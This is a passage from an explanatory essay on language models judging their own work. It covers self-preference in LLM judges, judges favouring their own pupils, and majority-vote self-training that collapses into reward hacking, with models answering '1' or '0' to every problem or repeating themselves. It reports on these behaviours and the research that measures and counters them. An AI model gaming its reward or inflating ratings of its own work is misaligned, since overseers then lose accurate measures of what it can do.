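| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 33% | −5 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47% | −23 points |

Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. The other model's answer might have been wrong in a more obvious way, so the comparison was repeated using only models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise.

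The fall of nearly 90% is partly because the old measure counted too much as self-preference. A judge that chose at random would pick its own wrong answer half the time, and the old measure would have counted all of those votes as harmful self-preference. The average also hides differences between models. Several of the larger models kept an excess of around 20 points, which would matter a good deal if they were ranking themselves against rivals.

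The negative figure for GPT-4 is less reliable. News summaries have no answer key, so Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5, from the same company, to decide which summaries were better. If GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's style, the GPT-4 summaries it still rejected would be unusually bad, and GPT-4 would be right to reject them too. For translation and other open-ended tasks, they used the majority verdict of three models from different companies. They acknowledge that labels produced by models may have their own biases, and recommend human labels for future work.

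Even a judge with no self-preference is not an independent check on itself if it tends to misjudge the questions it got wrong. In the second row of the table, Qwen2.5-72B gave other models' wrong answers a probability of about 43% on questions it had also got wrong, and it often still could not recognize the right answers to them. The control group shows that much of the problem is a lack of ability rather than self-preference, but both matter to a developer who lets a model mark its own work.

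### Taking the names off

Prose carries traces of its author, so a judge might favour a familiar style even without being told who wrote what. To avoid this, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models select story ingredients instead of writing prose. Each model chose 20 one-sentence ingredients from a list of 200, and repeated the task until it had made 30 selections. All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made each one.

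Seven of the ten language models gave their own selections higher scores, on average, than the others' selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. A statistical model that adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge reduced the average self-preference to 0.18 points, which was still significant. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers left out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks.

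Dropping two of the ten judges after seeing their scores invites suspicion, so Chae and colleagues also ran the analysis with all ten, letting the size of the effect vary from judge to judge. They again found no significant self-preference. But the judges varied widely, and an average near zero is compatible with some judges favouring their own work and others marking it down. The study's estimate of quality also came from the same ten judges, so it could not reveal a preference that all of them shared.

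In a second experiment, the researchers took pairs of selections that a judge had scored nearly equally, one its own and one another model's. They showed the judge each selection twice, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's own, and the true author made no significant difference. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections labeled as another model's.

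A smaller repeat with research proposals found a weaker effect of about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. The effect reversed for feasibility, where judges gave proposals slightly lower scores when told the proposals were their own. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2024. On one of their two sets of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to choose whichever summary carried their own name, even after the researchers had swapped the names. On the other set, swapping the names made no clear difference.

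Removing the names takes little effort, and these results are a good reason to do it, but they don't establish that blind judging is always enough. A simple program could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by guessing, but this signal may have been too weak for the judges to detect. An essay gives them many more clues about which model wrote it.

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to change the judge instead, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal calculations while it compared summaries. Three of their four versions reversed 97% of the model's unjustified votes for itself, but also reversed between 47% and 93% of its justified ones. The judge was still some way from impartial, since a model that always voted against itself would have scored 100% on both measures.

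### Models that share their mistakes

Using another developer's model as the judge, or several of them, helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Besides the 71 models on Helm, Kim and colleagues looked at 349 models on a second leaderboard. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A more accurate judge may therefore make errors closer to those of the models it grades.

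Random choice is a rather low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error, because every model that gave the correct answer would be marked wrong for the same choice. This could explain part of the agreement among the most accurate models, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

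*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but that figure overstates what the models know, since 15 guesses at a multiple-choice question will often include the right one. A user without the answer key also can't tell which model to believe on a given question.

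### Judges and their pupils

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, and may later use the larger model to judge the small one. Li and colleagues tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. The three larger models then judged the trained copies against one another.

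Their measure is the percentage by which a pupil's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate with the two teachers in the comparison. If GPT-4o gives its pupil 60% of the wins against Gemini's pupil, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's pupil only 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 percentage points, or 20% of the average. The final score is the average of the two pupils' percentages.

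| Connection between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o, Gemini and models related to them. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two teachers, the score was about zero. The measure detects only disagreement between judges, so this score doesn't rule out a bias that both judges shared.

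The teacher models could not reliably tell which answers came from their own student models, so asking a judge whether it recognizes a text is a poor safeguard. A small classifier trained for the task identified which of three student models wrote an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did contain identifiable traces. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

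Li and colleagues have some evidence that GPT-4o's preference for a student model's writing doesn't simply reflect good writing. They used pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a student model related to GPT-4. When GPT-4 disagreed with the people, it mostly favored the student model. It wrongly chose that model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with the help of a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. Calculating both figures required human judgments, since comparing one model's judgments with another's could not have produced them.

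### A developer's own model as witness

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its research and development AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the evidence, which came from internal records such as Slack messages.

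Claude models were judging how much Claude had done. Ordinary blind judging can't be used here, because the rater has to find out who did the work. Anthropic could still replace the names in the records with "worker A" and "worker B" and ask the rater which of them led.

The size of the increase offers some protection against rater bias. Suppose that in February a fifth of the work was close enough to the line for the rater to mistake it for work that Claude led. If the rater had made this mistake more than 5% of the time, the February figure would have been above 1%. In August, more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and people, but an error rate of 5% or less would have added less than five points. A constant bias therefore can't account for most of the 26%. A bias that changed over time might, for instance if Anthropic used a newer model to rate the later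 records, or if Claude had begun to write more of the records itself.

Anthropic says it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* because the public needs more information while the world considers slowing that development. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI, and the lack of standard methods. As its main safeguard, Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, give them access like that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor figures such as these. The evaluators would add the most if they rated a random sample of the records themselves before seeing Claude's ratings.

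Anthropic also trains Claude on a constitution, a document that describes the values and character the company wants it to have. If somebody then asks Claude whether these are good principles, it will probably say yes. Suppose this kind of training produces agreement 99% of the time when the principles are good and 95% when they are bad. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which raises the probability that the principles are good from 50% to 51%. A "no" has a ratio of 0.01/0.05, or one fifth, which lowers the probability from 50% to 17%. Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement, though it may only mean that the training didn't work.

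The 95% in this example is a guess. A developer could estimate the real figure by training a copy of the model, in the same way and for as long, on principles the developer considers bad, and then asking the copy what it thinks of them.

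## Language models trained on their own verdicts

Developers can also train a language model on its own verdicts. To train a model to solve problems, they usually need an answer key. The model attempts each problem several times, a program compares the final answers with the key, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Answer keys are expensive, and for the hardest problems they may not exist, so researchers have tried using the model's own answers as the key.

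### Majority-vote training

The best-known method takes a vote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used it on mathematics problems as follows:

1. Pick 16 problems and have the model answer each one 32 times, with some randomness so that the answers vary.
2. Find the commonest final answer to each problem. This is the pseudo-label, an answer that the model produced and that training then treats as correct.
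3. Give a reward of 1 to every attempt that ends in the pseudo-label and 0 to the others.
4. Adjust the model slightly so that the rewarded attempts become more likely.
5. Repeat with more problems, using the adjusted model.

At about the same time, *TTRL* (2025) applied this kind of training to the problems in a test, without their answers.

None of these steps depends on whether an answer is true. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let $p$ be the share of attempts at a problem that end in the majority answer. If training made full use of one round of rewards, the new share would be

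$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. When $\beta$ is 1, this multiplies the weight of the majority answer by $e$, or about 2.72, and then rescales all the shares so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose that 45% of a model's attempts give one particular wrong answer, 40% give the right answer, and 15% give something else. The wrong answer wins the vote. After one round its share is 69%, and the right answer has fallen to 23%. If the right answer had started with the 45% and the wrong one with the 40%, the same rule would have improved accuracy:

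| Rounds of training | Agreement with the vote, in either case | Accuracy if the favoured answer is wrong | Accuracy if the favoured answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 69% | 23% | 69% |
| 2 | 86% | 10% | 86% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% | 94% |

When a model is trained on its own votes, agreement among those votes rises just as fast whether the model is getting better or worse. The rise therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and someone who sees only the agreement can't tell which is happening. This feedback circularity ends in a performatively stable model, one that further training on its own votes would leave unchanged.

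He and colleagues prove that the model converges on the answer it favoured at the start, right or wrong, if that answer wins every vote and every update increases its share. Real updates are smaller than those in the table, so convergence takes more rounds. A different answer can also win when the vote is close. With 32 attempts and the starting shares above, the right answer would win by chance more than a third of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error from cases where the model favours a wrong answer. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but if the model favours a wrong answer, more samples also make that answer more likely to win.

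He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of using a vote. On 22 of them, the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Why it often helps at first

A majority vote among a model's answers is often more accurate than a single attempt. If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer easily wins the vote, and training on the winning answers can raise the model's success rate on that problem from 40% towards 100%.

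Even when a pseudo-label is wrong, many of the rewards based on it are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that at the start of training in *TTRL*, only 37% of the labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 100 times. The most common answer, which becomes the label, is wrong and comes up 8 times. The right answer comes up 4 times, and the other 88 attempts give assorted wrong answers. Those 88 attempts correctly get no reward, so 88% of the rewards are correct.

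The 92% makes the method look better than it is. In this example, all eight rewarded attempts are wrong, and a rule that never gave rewards would have been correct 96 times out of 100. The protection also disappears as the model becomes more consistent. After two rounds in the earlier example, 86% of attempts are rewarded for the wrong answer and 10% give the right answer but go unrewarded, so only 4% of the rewards are correct.

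One experiment by He and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained it on those votes. The model kept agreeing with its wrong answers to the 32 problems, but its accuracy on problems from two mathematics competitions rose.

### When wrong labels cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) offers an explanation. A model uses the same parameters, its internal numbers, for every problem. Each problem in a batch pushes these parameters in some direction, and training adds up the pushes before making one update. In the models studied, a problem's own push accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push the same way.

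Suppose 100 wrong labels each add an error of size 1 to the update. The errors sum to 100 if they all point the same way, but to only about √100, or 10, if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. The useful part of the update points in the same direction across problems, so it grows in proportion to the batch size and, in a large enough batch, outweighs the unrelated errors.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues took one set of answers and calculated which way different rewards would push the model. They compared each push with the push from rewards based on the true answers. A score of 1 means the two point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they point in opposing directions.

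| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Agreement with the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True rewards, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True rewards, some reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, more of them reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

(The 1.01 is a sampling error, since the true figure can't exceed 1.) Length-based reversals withheld rewards from the longest correct answers and gave them to the shortest incorrect ones. Random reversals made just as many rewards wrong, but the length-based ones favoured short answers on every problem, so their errors added up.

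On all five models the paper tested, the majority vote pushed in the same direction as the true answers, within the margin of error. The paper concludes that votes can replace verified answers when a model's mistakes are specific to individual problems, but expects them to fail when mistakes share a cause, such as a widespread misconception. Similarly, in Nora and Paul's factory, random oversights did little harm compared with the cracks that neither could see.

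The result describes single updates, but small differences can build up over a long run. Wilson and colleagues trained one model twice on the same problems, once with votes and once with true answers, and report results up to the twentieth step. Even within those steps, errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. On a test of 500 problems, the model's own majority answer was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on true answers. Twenty steps is much too short a run to show what other researchers have seen later in training.

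### Collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy. With two of the training sets, it worked about as well as training on true answers.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy rose for the first 400 to 600 steps, reaching 75% of the level eventually reached by training on true answers, then fell sharply as the model's reward jumped. By step 1,200 the model was answering "1" to every problem, along with some incoherent words. Its attempts all agreed, so they all earned the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the method rewards consistency whether or not the answers are correct, so giving the same answer to everything perfectly solves the task they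 had set. This habit is also an error shared across all the problems, the kind that Wilson and colleagues expect to survive in a large batch.

The model may still be able to work out the right answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it would take 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a wheel. In both cases, all its attempts gave 0 and earned the full reward.

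He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent collapse. They trained another small model on DAPO with five rewards computed from its own output, one of them the majority vote, and varied four settings for each. Nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination they assembled collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which favours short answers, and the model's answers became too brief. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the whole answer, and the model learned to lower the average by repeating itself.

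He et al. trained the model for 600 steps on random selections of problems from DAPO. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat et al. suggest that with only a few problems, the model soon settles on one answer to each, so all its attempts earn the same reward and training has nothing left to reinforce. A large set keeps supplying problems on which its attempts still disagree, and the model can easily make them agree by giving every problem the same answer.

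Gupta and Joshi collect similar failures from other studies. In one, the share of correct attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

Average accuracy can also rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 60% of its attempts and another in 20%, and training changes these figures to 100% and 0%. Its average has risen from 40% to 50%, but the right answer to the harder problem no longer appears, so it can't be chosen in later votes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such losses. According to Gupta and Joshi, its three models together lost 21.6% of the problems and newly learned 0.7%, while their accuracy on single attempts stayed level or improved.

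### Remedies from inside

Some remedies change how the model's own answers become rewards. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, note that when rewards depend on a majority vote, a model can earn them by answering "0" to every problem. They instead reward attempts whose intermediate steps already point to the final answer, and report accuracy comparable to that of training on true answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude from several studies that methods without an outside signal can delay collapse but can't correct a vote that is systematically wrong.

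Shafayat and colleagues had some success with frozen labels, which they took from the original model's votes before training and never updated. Answering "1" to everything then earns very little reward, because the labels no longer change with the model. Training was much more stable and about as effective, though every mistake in the original votes stayed in the labels. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but delivered much less of the update that true answers would have given. The two findings may be compatible, since one concerns the result of a long run and the other how much a model gains from each update.

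Training only on the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse for three passes through the problems. The researchers could pick these easy problems without an answer key by choosing the ones on which the original model's attempts agreed most.

### How little outside information is needed

The simplest outside check is to use a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on all their test sets, so a small set is enough to find the peak. They needed only 1 per cent of the DAPO dataset, or about 174 problems. Stopping at the peak preserves the early gains but does not make longer training workable.

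Other methods use outside information during training. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes the majority answer and uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to decide whether to reward it. If the system finds no proof, the majority answer gets no special credit. Gupta and Joshi report that this matched training on true answers for three models. In one case, the average scores over nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56. However, Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement means the same as the original problem. Gupta and Joshi put the whole procedure's precision at 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it approved were wrong.

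*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses true answers for a few problems and votes for the rest. According to Gupta and Joshi, true answers to 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method selected those problems, but the same number of answers to randomly selected problems did not. This makes sense, because a true answer changes nothing on a problem where the vote was already right.

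The most surprising result in the survey is that a verifier using an outside tool improved training even though only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct. The researchers gave approved answers extra weight in the vote, and this beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark they tried.

A small example shows how such a poor verifier can help. Out of 100 attempts at a problem, 20 give the right answer, 24 give the commonest wrong answer, and 56 give assorted other wrong answers. The verifier approves 60% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones:

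| | Attempts | Approved | Votes if approved attempts count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Commonest wrong answer | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Assorted wrong answers | 56 | 14 | 70, divided among many answers |

Only 12 of the 32 attempts the verifier approved (37.5%) are right. But it approves a right answer 2.4 times as often as a wrong one, and that likelihood ratio is enough to change the result of the vote. The verifier would not have helped if it had approved the model's wrong answer as often as the right one. Using it more strictly, by discarding the attempts it rejected, made the results worse.

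A model can sometimes usefully check its own answers when checking is easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this with puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9. Finding 3 × 5 + 9 takes some searching, but checking it is quick. They had a model judge its own solutions to 4,000 of these puzzles and trained it on the verdicts. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them, but they recovered, and its true success rate kept rising. The success rate of a version that was better at following instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Although the verdicts came from the model itself, they depended on whether the arithmetic was right, not on how often the model had given that answer.

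### Drawing out and finding out

Training can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves some of the time, such as in four attempts out of ten, without giving it any new information. The results of Wilson and colleagues suggest that majority-vote training mostly does this. Training on the model's own majority votes raised its accuracy on a single attempt by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points gained from training on true answers. When the model could instead take a vote of 64 attempts, training on votes added only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for true answers. The model mostly learned to give in one attempt the answers it would previously have reached by voting.

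The model did gain a little more than that. Of 134 hard test problems, the original model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on votes for other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance would explain. Skills practised on the other problems had evidently carried over. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a vote can't contain more information about which answers deserve a reward than the answers do. A gain like this one is still possible, because a mathematical answer follows from the question, and a model can get better at working it out without learning new facts.

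Higher test scores are not always evidence that the votes taught the model anything. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Shafayat and colleagues used. Its score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained on true answers. One proposed explanation is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a model from another family. Random rewards did little for other model families, and the gains largely vanished on a newer test. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so a run with random rewards would be a useful control for many of them.

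A model can't learn a new fact about the world from its own votes. Suppose a chemist makes a compound after the model's training has ended, and it boils at either 81°C or 94°C. The model can estimate the boiling point from the chemistry it knows, and voting may improve the estimate. But its training text would have been the same in either case, and so would its votes, so they aren't evidence for one temperature over the other (their likelihood ratio is 1). More rounds of voting can make the model certain of one temperature without making it more likely to be right.

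The experiments do not test this directly, because most of them used mathematics. He and colleagues discuss a form of training that could supply such facts without a human grader. The model reads part of a document that someone else wrote, predicts the next words, and earns a reward when its prediction matches the text. If the document is the chemist's report, the model can learn the boiling point from it, because the figure in the report depends on the temperature at which the compound boiled.
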